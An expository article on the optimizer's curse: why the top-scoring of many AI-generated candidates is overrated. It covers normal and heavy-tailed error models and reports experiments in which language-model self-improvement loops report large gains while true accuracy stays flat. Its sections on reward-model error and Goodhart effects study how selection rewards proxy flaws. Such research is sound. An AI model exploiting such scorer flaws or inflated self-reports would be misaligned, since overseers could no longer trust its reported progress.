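# How selection error grows with the number of AI-generated candidates

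## Choosing the highest score when scores contain errors

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest-scoring option to turn out worse than its score, even when none of the individual scores is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each of a firm's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the effect appears wherever someone ranks options by an error-prone measure and takes the top one. They cite earlier observations by K. C. Brown, who noted in 1974 that revenue estimates for the capital projects firms adopt look too optimistic, and by J. R. Harrison and J. G. March, who analysed "postdecision surprises" in 1984.

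Language models have increased the scale of this old problem, since a model can write a thousand options almost as easily as ten. Suppose a company wants a new script for its customer-service chats. It has a model write n scripts, tries each one on 600 customers, and counts a customer's problem as solved if the customer does not write again within a day. Then it adopts the script with the highest percentage of solved problems. Engineers call this method best-of-n selection, which means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer here is a short trial. In AI development it is more often a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs as a stand-in for human judgement or correctness.

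A few symbols make the problem exact. The number of scripts, n, is the candidate count. Each script has a score S, the percentage that its trial records, and a true value V, the percentage of future customers whose problem it would really solve. The error X is the difference, so that

S = V + X.

The winner is the script with the highest score. Its overestimate is its score minus its true value, which is the winner's X. The expected overestimate is the average of this X over many repetitions of the whole procedure, from writing the scripts to picking one. The company never observes the true value V. Smith and Winkler describe the true value of an alternative as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. In their example, a $50,000 consulting study stands in for one that would cost millions.

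### Why unbiased scores still mislead

Suppose two scripts each solve exactly 60% of problems, and each trial is equally likely to score 58 or 62. Each score is unbiased because its error averages zero. The company adopts the script with the higher score, which is 62 in three of the four equally likely pairs of results and 58 only when both trials come out low. The winner's score therefore averages 61, one point too high, because the company discards the lower score.

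The same thing happens with any number of scripts of any quality. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps. Call the winner w and the truly best script b; they may or may not be the same script. Then

S_w − V_w ≥ S_w − V_b ≥ S_b − V_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because no script has a higher true value than b, so subtracting V_b takes away at least as much as subtracting V_w. The right-hand one holds because no script has a higher score than w. Over many trials, the last term averages zero because it is the error of b, a script fixed before anyone looked at the scores. The first term is the overestimate, so its average cannot be below zero, and it is above zero if there is any chance that another script outscores b. The argument holds whatever the shape of the errors, and whether or not they are independent of one another.

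Smith and Winkler's basic case has three options, each with a true value of zero and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The winner's score averages 0.85, all of which is overestimate because the true values are zero. The overestimate is proportional to the size of the errors. For a script that solves 60% of problems, the score in a trial on 600 customers has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so with three such scripts the company should expect a winning score of about 61.7%. In the part of the paper that Ben-Haim reprints, the overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, so it grows more slowly as options are added. With ten such scripts, the winner would look about 3 percentage points better than it is.

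Equal options are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also spread the three true values out, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same unit error. The wider the separation Δ, the more often the truly best option wins, and if it always won the overestimate would vanish, because that option's own score is unbiased. The numbers they first printed for this case were wrong, however. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the mistake down to an error in their simulation model and issued new ones:

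| Separation Δ | Expected overestimate, as first printed | Expected overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Real differences between options do not eliminate the problem, so the correction matters to anyone who hopes they will. If the scripts were separated by one standard deviation, the company would pick the best one almost three times in four, but the expected overestimate would still be 0.54, well over half its value for identical scripts. The old figures still circulate in copies of the 2006 paper.

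### Overestimating a good choice and making a bad one

The highest-scoring candidate can be the right choice and still fall short of its score. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is an overly optimistic naive estimate of the decision's outcome, not a bad decision. In the case of identical scripts, for example, the company cannot choose wrongly, yet the overestimate is at its largest.

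Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, put the relation into an identity for A/B tests, the randomized trials in which firms compare versions of a web page or a message. Regret, in their usage, is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. The overestimate then splits exactly in two:

overestimate = (winner's score − true value of the best option) + regret.

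If three scripts truly solve 58, 60 and 62% of problems and trials have the usual 2-point error (the Δ = 1.0 row of the table), the winner's score averages 62.45 and its true value averages 61.36. Of this 1.09-point gap, 0.45 is the excess of the winner's score over the best script's true value of 62, and 0.64 is regret, the loss from sometimes adopting a weaker script. Selection still helps the company, since a script picked at random would solve 60% on average.

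The identity also suggests how the 2006 misprint arose. The misprinted column matches the first component alone, which is the winner's score minus the true value of the *best* option, to within about a hundredth. This component leaves out regret, so it shrinks much too fast as the options' true values move further apart.

If the company only has to adopt one of the new scripts, the overestimate does no harm by itself, but it can when the winning score is used in a further decision. Berman and colleagues describe a "champion-challenger" test, in which a firm already has a well-tuned default and wants to know whether a new option is enough of an improvement to justify switching. Say the company's present script solves 61% of problems, a figure it knows well from years of use, and the model writes three new ones that all truly solve 60%. At least one new script will score above 61% about two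 times in three. A company that takes the scores at face value will switch whenever this happens, and its success rate will fall by one percentage point. The comparison is unfair because only the new script's score was selected for being high. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull every score toward a prior expectation before comparing, by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

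So far X has come from sampling noise, the chance differences in which 600 customers met which script. Repeating the trial tests for this noise, because the luck that helped a script win doesn't carry over to 600 new customers. The winner of three identical scripts, which scored 61.7 on average the first time, will average 60 the second. Using more customers also helps, since going from 600 to 2,400 per script cuts the standard deviation from 2 points to 1. Berman and colleagues analyze only this kind of error, because the average outcome in an A/B test does converge on the quantity their decision-maker wants to know.

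The company's measure has another flaw, which testing on more customers won't fix. It counts every customer who doesn't write again as a success. Suppose a script sends people in circles until many give up. If it solves 45% of problems and another 20% of customers leave without writing again, the trial records 65%. A second trial will also record 65%, give or take the noise. This part of the error is a standing discrepancy, which repeats at every measurement because the measure and the goal differ. It can also make a score too low. If a friendly script invites people to report back, the trial will count their grateful replies as failures.

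Persistent errors are the main concern when the scorer is a reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true utility plus an error term, the same sum as S = V + X. They attribute the error to insufficient training data, human biases and other flaws in how the model learned to score. If the model always gives the same text the same score, scoring it again reproduces the same error.

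"Unbiased" here describes the average over all the scripts the model might have written at a given level of true quality. Some score too high and others too low, and these discrepancies can average zero even though the score for the run-around script is always biased by 20 points. If they do, Ben-Haim's two inequalities still hold, and choosing the top score favours scripts with a large positive discrepancy just as it favours lucky ones. A fresh trial exposes luck, but a discrepancy persists through every rerun of the same trial. The company can detect it only by measuring something closer to what it wants, for instance by phoning customers a week later.

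### How common very large errors are

How far the winner's score can mislead depends more on how often the measure goes very wrong than on its typical error, because extreme scores collect at the top of a long ranking. Statisticians classify distributions by their tails, meaning the probabilities of values far from the middle. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the difference with a poll of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, an average of six feet, the likely explanation is that many of them are a little tall. But if their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million followers, and the other 49 add little to the total.

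*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, and light-tailed otherwise. Follower counts are heavy-tailed, while heights and the normal distribution are light-tailed. Under an exponential distribution, each further step of the same size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. If the mean is 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and of one above 20 about 1 in 485 million. For the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution that the book compares with it, the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 400.

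In the company's trial, sampling noise is light-tailed: with 600 customers per script, a 10-point sampling error would be a five-standard-deviation event. Discrepancies can be heavy-tailed. Most scripts may be off by a point or two while an occasional one, like the run-around script, is off by 20. Strictly speaking, a score with a maximum, such as a percentage, cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues face the same problem with reward models, which can take only finitely many texts as input. They treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed, in the sense that matters in practice, if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

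### The baseline assumptions

The simplest version of the problem assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one generator. The same model writes every script from the same instructions, and the quality of one script and the error in its score can't be used to predict those of another. It also assumes that the error in a script's score is independent of the script's true value, so good and bad scripts are equally likely to be overrated.

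Neither assumption holds exactly, and both are relaxed below. Scripts from one model resemble each other, and scores that share an input share its errors. Smith and Winkler's example is a set of plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. Shared errors reduce the curse. If the two scripts in the 58-or-62 example always scored high together or low together, the winner's score would average exactly 60, because choosing between two equal scores would not favor the higher error. The second assumption is more fragile. Kwa and colleagues need it for several of their theorems and concede that it "seems to be violated in practice". The run-around script shows one way this can happen, since driving customers away both lowers its true value and raises its error.

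## Growth of the overestimate when errors are normally distributed

If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the baseline assumptions give exact formulas for the winner. Count everything from the average candidate, so that V and X both have a mean of zero, and write σ_V and σ_X for their standard deviations. Because the error is independent of the true value, the variances add: σ_S² = σ_V² + σ_X². The reliability r is the share of the variance of scores that comes from true value:

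r = σ_V² / σ_S².

Suppose the true success rates of the customer-service scripts have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Testing each script on 600 customers adds an error with the same standard deviation, so r is 0.5. With 2,400 customers per script, the error's standard deviation would fall to 1 point and r would rise to 0.8.

### Splitting the winner's score

Let m_n be the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores also have mean 0, but their standard deviation is σ_S, so the winner's expected score is m_n·σ_S.

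To find how much of that score is real, write each candidate's true value as a fixed fraction of its score plus a remainder U:

V = r·S + U.

The covariance of U with S is σ_V² − r·σ_S², which the definition of r makes zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so a candidate's score carries no information about its remainder. Picking the highest score therefore favours neither high nor low remainders, and the winner's U averages zero. That gives three results:

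winner's expected score = m_n·σ_S

winner's expected true value = r·m_n·σ_S

expected overestimate = (1 − r)·m_n·σ_S

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) identifies the second line as the breeder's equation, which is older than the literature on the optimizer's curse. Animal breeders use it to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in the offspring. The third line can also be written as σ_X·√(1 − r)·m_n, which *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives for one evaluator who scores many items. This form makes it easier to see that, for errors of a given size, real differences between candidates shrink the overestimate by the factor √(1 − r).

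### The expected maximum of n normal draws

The candidate count enters these formulas only through m_n. The largest of n draws lies below x only if all n of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw lies below x. Ben-Haim differentiates this to get the distribution of the maximum, and averaging x over that distribution gives

m_n = n ∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

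where φ is the standard normal density. There is no simple closed formula for general n, so people integrate numerically or use an approximation.

The usual approximation for m_n is √(2 ln n), which can be derived with a rough argument. The chance that one draw exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). Among n draws, the expected number above x is n times that chance, and the largest draw should lie near the x where this number is one. Setting n·e^(−x²/2) = 1 gives x = √(2 ln n). The square root and the logarithm both slow the growth. Going from 10 candidates to 500 about doubles m_n, from 1.54 to 3.04, but doubling it again, to 6.09, requires a billion candidates.

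The rough argument drops a factor, however. For large x the chance of exceeding x is closer to e^(−x²/2) divided by 2.5x, so at x = 4 the simple expression is about ten times too large. The approximation consequently puts the maximum too high, and it is worst for small n. At n = 10 it gives 2.15 where the exact value is 1.54, an excess of 39%. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which tabulates exact values up to n = 200, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". The excess is still 15% at a thousand candidates and 8% at a million. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, advise against using it at all unless n is "fantastically large". They derive the leading correction, which subtracts

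(ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln n)), with γ ≈ 0.577,

and brings the figure for 10,000 draws from 4.29 down to 3.87, against an exact 3.85. Their simplest replacement is the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/n. It is 0.03 too high at n = 50 and correct to two decimals at a hundred million. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, fitted a formula that needs no normal tables, m_n ≈ (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for n between 2 and 100 million.

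Correcting a winning score requires the more accurate values, because with ten candidates a correction computed from √(2 ln n) would be 39% too large.

### A constant share of a growing score

The table takes σ_V = σ_X = 1, so that r = 0.5 and σ_S = 1.41.

| Candidates n | m_n | √(2 ln n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
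| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Increasing the number of candidates from ten to a million more than triples both the overestimate and the winner's true value. Error accounts for half of the expected winning score in every row because its share is 1 − r, which does not depend on n. With a reliability of 0.8, the share would be a fifth. A larger search therefore finds a better winner, but the winner's score is less accurate in absolute terms.

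For the company, each standard deviation equals 2 percentage points, so the best-scoring of ten scripts would score 64.4% but actually solve 62.2% of problems. The best-scoring of a thousand would score 69.2% but solve 64.6%. The extra 990 scripts improve real performance by 2.4 points, but if the company budgets based on the score, it will expect a gain of 4.8 points.

The risk of ending up with a poor candidate also falls. The remainder U has a standard deviation of σ_V·√(1 − r), here 0.71, whatever the score. So a candidate that scores 2.18 is truly below average about one time in 16, and one that scores 6.88 less than once in a million. This drop in risk depends heavily on the errors being normally distributed, and may not occur if their tails are heavier.

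Noise still makes the choice itself worse. The truly best of n candidates has an expected value of m_n·σ_V, but the winner's expected value is only √r times that, or 71% of it when r is 0.5. The shortfall is the regret from the earlier identity. At that r, it grows from 0.45 with ten candidates to 1.42 with a million, because a larger pool contains better candidates that the chooser can miss.

### Candidates that are all equally good

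For identical candidates, like the three equal scripts earlier, r is zero and the whole apparent gain is error. The overestimate is then m_n·σ_X, which is 4.86 error standard deviations with a million candidates. Similarly, Arbuzov notes that when bidders value the same item, the one with the largest error wins.

The chooser can't tell from the winning score alone that this has happened. If all the variance in scores came from error, the table's winning scores would be exactly the same, but its true values would all be zero. The chooser has to learn r from other information. The company can do this because it knows that the sampling error of its trials is about 2 points. If its scripts' scores have a standard deviation of 2.83 points, half of the variance is left over for real differences. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the scripts are probably about equally good and the top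 score is uninformative. However, this method counts a standing discrepancy as a real difference, which makes r look higher than it is.

Differences in true value reduce the overestimate more slowly here than in Smith and Winkler's three-option example. When they fixed the true values at −3, 0 and +3, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the expected overestimate fell to 0.07. The expected overestimate is 0.27 when three true values are drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 3, because some draws are close together and errors then determine which candidate is selected.

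### Errors that all candidates share

An error that raises every score by the same amount cannot change which candidate comes first. Hu and Tang build this into their model by splitting the error in two:

score = true value + c + own error,

where c is common to all the candidates in a comparison. The common part drops out of the ranking, so only each candidate's own error belongs in the reliability that governs selection. It still moves the winner's score up or down along with all the others, but on a freshly drawn test it averages zero.

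If half of the error variance in the table were common to all candidates, the variance that affects the ranking would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the reliability would rise to two thirds. With ten candidates, the winner's true value would then average 1.26 instead of 1.09, and the overestimate would average 0.63 instead of 1.09. Scoring every candidate on the same test questions has this advantage because an unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores.

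The error shared by all the candidates matters again when the chooser compares the winner with something outside the pool. If the company tests all its new scripts during a week of easy questions, they will all look better than the old script, whose 61% comes from years of ordinary weeks.

An error that several *judges* share about one candidate is much more harmful, because it changes the ranking and averaging over judges doesn't remove it. In Arbuzov's example, a panel of language models scores 20 equally good models for a leaderboard. Each judge's scores include a bias for or against each model's style, plus random noise. With one judge, the winner's overestimate would make a model that succeeds half the time appear to succeed 89% of the time. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce that to 66%. If their biases correlate at 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 74%, and no number of such judges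 would reduce it below 71%.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the normal model on systems that improve themselves by trial and selection. They used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen language models, mostly the small Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round it sees the current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The system scores them on a small selection set, which is the same in every round, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 items held out from selection.

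The three tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC, 50 labels), classifying bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77, 77 labels), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

The formulas apply with n = 4 and m_4 = 1.03. Suppose the rewrites' true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points, which is typical of the TREC runs, and testing on 16 items gives each rewrite an independent error of 5.6 points. The best-scoring rewrite will appear to beat the average of its round by 9.2 points, of which 5.6 are real. With 256 items, the error falls to 1.4 points, and almost all of a 7.3-point lead is real.

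To test the prediction, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite from a set of runs on the held-out items. They repeatedly split these items into a mock selection set of 8 to 256 items and a remainder, which they treated as the truth. For each split, they picked the best rewrite of each round on the first part and measured what fraction of its lead remained on the second. In theory, this fraction equals r. Across nine settings, the fraction predicted by the normal formula differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. The difference fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one. The normal formula did worse because a few rewrites were extremely bad, which makes r look higher than it is for ordinary rewrites. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the setting. Because the predictions and observations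 came from the same runs, the test supports the formula more than it supports the ability to forecast selection error in advance.

A harder test used estimates from a separate pilot to predict what working loops would report. In these loops a rewrite must also beat the current instruction, which adds a second layer of selection. If a single rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise, it is accepted only when its error is large enough to hide that deficit, and its average error when accepted is 1.53 standard deviations. With this effect included, the model predicted that rewrites accepted in the first round would overstate their gains by 9.0 points with 16 items, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages over 72 acceptances were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Predictions for single settings were off by several points in both directions, so the agreement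 holds only on average.

After 20 rounds the errors had accumulated. In the main study, for which Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance, each setting had eight runs per size of selection set:

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess of final score over true accuracy, 16 items | Same, 64 items | Same, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
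| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction fits the formula fairly well. Sixteen times as many items cut the error's standard deviation to a quarter, so the overestimate should fall by a factor of 4 if the candidates barely differ and by up to 16 if their real differences are large. In the four settings it fell by factors of about 12, 13, 5 and 4. The comparison is rough because the formula describes one choice on fresh items, while these loops made twenty choices on the same items.

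A bigger selection set also produced better instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. On the other two tasks, little real improvement was available at any size.

### Reporting gains while performance falls

When selection happens only once, adding candidates never makes the winner worse. Repeated selection can make it worse, because each round compares new candidates with an incumbent that may be better than all of them. Hu and Tang prove this for an extreme case in which every rewrite is equally harmful and each round uses a fresh selection set. The loop accepts a rewrite whenever random error in the scores outweighs the harm, so every accepted rewrite shows a measured gain but lowers true performance.

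Suppose each rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, with no error common to all the rewrites. The best of four will appear to beat the current instruction in 83% of rounds. In those rounds the measured gain will average 4.9 points while accuracy drops by 2, so the loop loses about 1.7 points per round on average. With one rewrite per round, the loop would accept 36% of the time and lose 0.7 points per round. Extra candidates do harm here because all of them are equally bad, and testing more makes it more likely that one passes by luck. With a larger selection set of 256 items, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points, and the four-rewrite loop would accept in 27% of rounds.

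Real loops come fairly close to these conditions. On TREC, most first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction improved it, but in later rounds only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the instruction they were meant to replace. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items, simple acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision.

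The evidence that accuracy falls over a whole run is weak. In an early set of three runs on Banking77, accuracy ended 5.4 points below the start, but that loss was not statistically significant and did not recur in the main study. The eight runs with 16 items in the main study ended 0.6 points below where they began, give or take 0.7, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. This is strong evidence that the runs appeared to improve when they had not.

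Reusing the selection set may limit how much later gains are overstated. An instruction accepted partly by luck on 16 items keeps its inflated score, and the next rewrite has to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It would explain why later acceptances with 16 items overstated their gains by 5.2 points, when the fresh-set model implied 9.7. Lock-in could also block real improvements, although their experiments did not isolate either effect.

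Lock-in may also explain why stricter acceptance rules failed to help. Hu and Tang compared simple acceptance with three alternatives, each on 16 items:

- A significance test at the 5% level accepted almost nothing. On TREC it ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind simple acceptance for the two models.
- Select-then-confirm picks a winner on half of the items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind on average, with a standard error of 1.2.
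- A Bayesian rule used a pilot study to estimate each rewrite's true gain and accepted only if the estimate was positive. It ended 2.1 points behind, with a standard error of 1.1.

In the replayed single decisions, the Bayesian rule outperformed simple acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted 8% of the time instead of 44%. That advantage disappeared in complete runs on reused items, where the incumbent's inflated score already makes acceptance harder.

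Stronger models and better starting instructions also produce overestimates. Hu and Tang had the newer Qwen3.5-4B refine an instruction that was already competent. Over eight runs with 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. They also ran GEPA, a published optimizer that rewrites instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, GEPA had a pool of 91 candidates on TREC by the time of the comparison and reported a gain of 45.0 points, of which 18.5 were real. With 256 items and the same number of scored answers, it had only 9 candidates and reported a gain of 17.0 points, while the true gain was 19.0. For the 16-item run, the normal formula predicted an overestimate of 14.1 points, but the actual overestimate was 26.5. GEPA had already used the same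 16 items to decide which candidates entered the pool, so the candidates were not the independent draws that the formula assumes.

Reporting a loop's progress accurately takes less scoring than making the loop reliable. Hu and Tang scored only the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this added a tenth to the amount of scoring done on candidates. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking each reported gain by the loop's own estimate of r needed no extra scoring and removed most of the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

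## Growth of the overestimate when large errors are more common

With normal errors, the overestimate grows slowly, at the same rate as m_n. With other kinds of error, it can grow much faster. The simplest case is again a set of equally good candidates, where the expected overestimate is the expected maximum of n errors. When candidates differ in quality, heavy-tailed errors also affect the winner's true value, but that effect builds on this simpler case.

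Hansen (2020) shows in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* that the chance of a fresh draw exceeding the largest of n draws averages 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. With 999 candidates, the winner's error is therefore about a one-in-a-thousand error on any measure, but the size of a one-in-a-thousand error differs between measures.

The typical largest error is roughly the value x at which n times the chance of exceeding x equals one, the same rule that gave √(2 ln n) for the normal distribution. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, apply this rule to several other distributions. For errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. For exponential errors with a mean of 1, e^(−x) = 1/n gives ln n. For a power law, c·x^(−α) = 1/n gives (c·n)^(1/α). If the company writes a hundred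 times as many scripts, the typical largest error rises by 4.6 under this exponential distribution, but becomes 4.6 times as large under a power law with α = 3.

### Three families of maxima

A theorem similar to the central limit theorem describes the maximum of many draws instead of their average. If the distribution of the maximum, shifted and rescaled as n grows, settles into a fixed shape, that shape must be one of three types. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett studied these possible limits in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko established the exact conditions for each in 1943.

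The largest of n exponential errors lies below ln n + z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches the Gumbel limit, exp(−e^(−z)), as n grows. Every other distribution in the Gumbel family has the same limit after suitable rescaling. The family includes the normal distribution and most others whose tails fall faster than any power of x. Power laws belong to the Fréchet family, whose limit is exp(−y^(−α)) for positive y. The Weibull family covers errors with a ceiling, such as the uniform distribution, if the chance of landing within a small distance of the ceiling shrinks as a power of that distance.

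These families do not match the division into light and heavy tails. A lognormal variable, one whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed but belongs to the Gumbel family. If its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the largest of n draws grows roughly like e^√(2 ln n), which is eventually larger than any power of ln n but smaller than any positive power of n. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) places the lognormal between the exponential and the power law. It also lists a distribution that has an upper limit but belongs to the Gumbel family, because its density falls to zero so quickly near that limit.

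### The expected largest error

The table shows the expected largest error in standard deviations, after subtracting the mean so that the errors average zero.

| Errors | Family | Growth with n | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Weibull | towards a ceiling | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Normal | Gumbel | √(ln n) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | Gumbel | ln n | 4.2 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
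| Lognormal | Gumbel | e^√(2 ln n) | 5.5 | 22 | 61 |
| Power law, α = 3 | Fréchet | n^(1/3) | 5.5 | 32 | 155 |

The exponential row can be calculated with a sum. If the errors have a mean of 1, the smallest of n errors averages 1/n, the gap between it and the next smallest averages 1/(n − 1), and so on up to the last gap, which averages 1. The largest error therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.577. For n = 10,000, the sum is 9.79. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the largest error averages 8.79 standard deviations above the mean.

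For the power-law row, let the chance of exceeding x be x^(−3) for every x above 1. The mean is 1.5 and the mean square is 3, so the standard deviation is √(3 − 2.25) = 0.866. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the exact mean of the largest of n draws, n·B(n, 2/3), where B is the beta function. (Its exponent would be 4 here, because it describes the density rather than the tail.) For n of 100 or more, this mean is within about 0.1% of Γ(2/3)·n^(1/3), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(2/3) = 1.354. The general constant, Γ(1 − 1/α) for tail exponent α, also appears in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), which uses the same growth rates to calculate how the benefit of rankings and recommendations increases with the number of items. With a million candidates, the largest draw averages 135.4, which is (135.4 − 1.5)/0.866 = 155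 standard deviations above the mean.

The last three distributions have large errors only on the high side. If equally large errors also occurred on the low side, the figures would be smaller but would grow at the same rates. For example, a two-sided exponential distribution gives 9.7 at a million candidates instead of 13.4.

Some real quantities seem to have tail indexes below 3, which make very large values even more common. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates indexes for twelve quantities that seem to follow power laws, ranging from 0.8 for the intensity of wars to 2.5 for sales of bestselling books. Measurement errors may not resemble these quantities, but if they did, the overestimate would grow even faster than in the bottom row. At α = 2 or below, the standard deviation is infinite, so the overestimate can't be measured in standard deviations as it is in the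 table. At α = 1 or below, the expected overestimate is also infinite, even though every actual search returns a finite score.

Heavy tails also make the overestimate harder to predict. With a million normal errors, the largest lies between 4.5 and 5.3 standard deviations nine times in ten. For the power law with α = 3, the corresponding range is 78 to 309 standard deviations. In general, according to Pruszczyk and Schehr, the spread of the maximum shrinks like 1/√(2 ln n) for normal errors, stays constant for exponential ones and grows in proportion to the maximum for power laws.

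The gap between the largest error and the second largest also grows when large errors are more common. Among a million errors, the formula of Gabaix and colleagues gives an expected gap of 0.2 standard deviations for the normal distribution, 1 for the exponential and 52 for the power law. If true quality varies only moderately, a script that scores far above all the others is more likely to have a large measurement error than to be exceptionally good.

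### One big jump

Suppose two independent errors add up to an unusually large total. If both are standard normal and the total is 8, an even split of 4 and 4 is about 8,100 times as likely as a split of 7 and 1. Under the power law with α = 3, an uneven split is more likely. If the total is 100, a split of 98 and 2 is about 26,000 times as likely as 50 and 50. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, where every split is equally likely because the joint density e^(−a)·e^(−b) depends only on the total, a + b.

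Probability theorists call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states that, at extreme values, the sum of several heavy-tailed draws has the same tail as the largest of them. The principle holds for subexponential distributions, which include the lognormal and the power laws. Kwa and colleagues define these as distributions for which, as x grows, the ratio of the chance that the sum of two draws exceeds x to the chance that one draw does approaches exactly two. The ratio is two because either draw could be the one that jumps.

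A script's error might combine normally distributed sampling noise with a heavy-tailed discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Even if the noise is larger for most scripts, the discrepancy will determine the largest error once n is big enough. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* proves a version of this for sums of two power-law terms. The term with the smaller tail index sets the growth rate, and its weight affects only the constant factor.

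Averaging also works less well than usual. Suppose the company ranked equally good scripts by average sales per customer, and individual purchases followed the power law with α = 3. Averaging over 600 customers would cut the standard deviation by a factor of 24.5, as it would for any independent errors. But an average that is far too high is most likely to result from one customer's enormous order, so the averages keep the same tail index of 3. Among a million scripts, the largest error would be about 54 standard deviations of these averages, compared with 4.9 if the averages were normally distributed. The script with that error would rank first, probably because of a single customer's order.

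### Where heavy-tailed errors come from

Errors across a set of candidates can be heavy-tailed even when no individual measurement has a heavy-tailed error, because some measurements may be less precise than others. Say the company tests 10,000 scripts that all solve 60% of problems, but a fault ends the trials of 100 of them after six customers. Among the 9,900 full trials, the best score will be about 68%. In a short trial, the chance of solving all six problems is 0.6^6, or 4.7%, so about five of the short trials will record 100%. Although only 1% of the trials are short, the winner is practically certain to come from them, and 99% of the time it will score 100%, which overstates its success rate by 40 percentage points.

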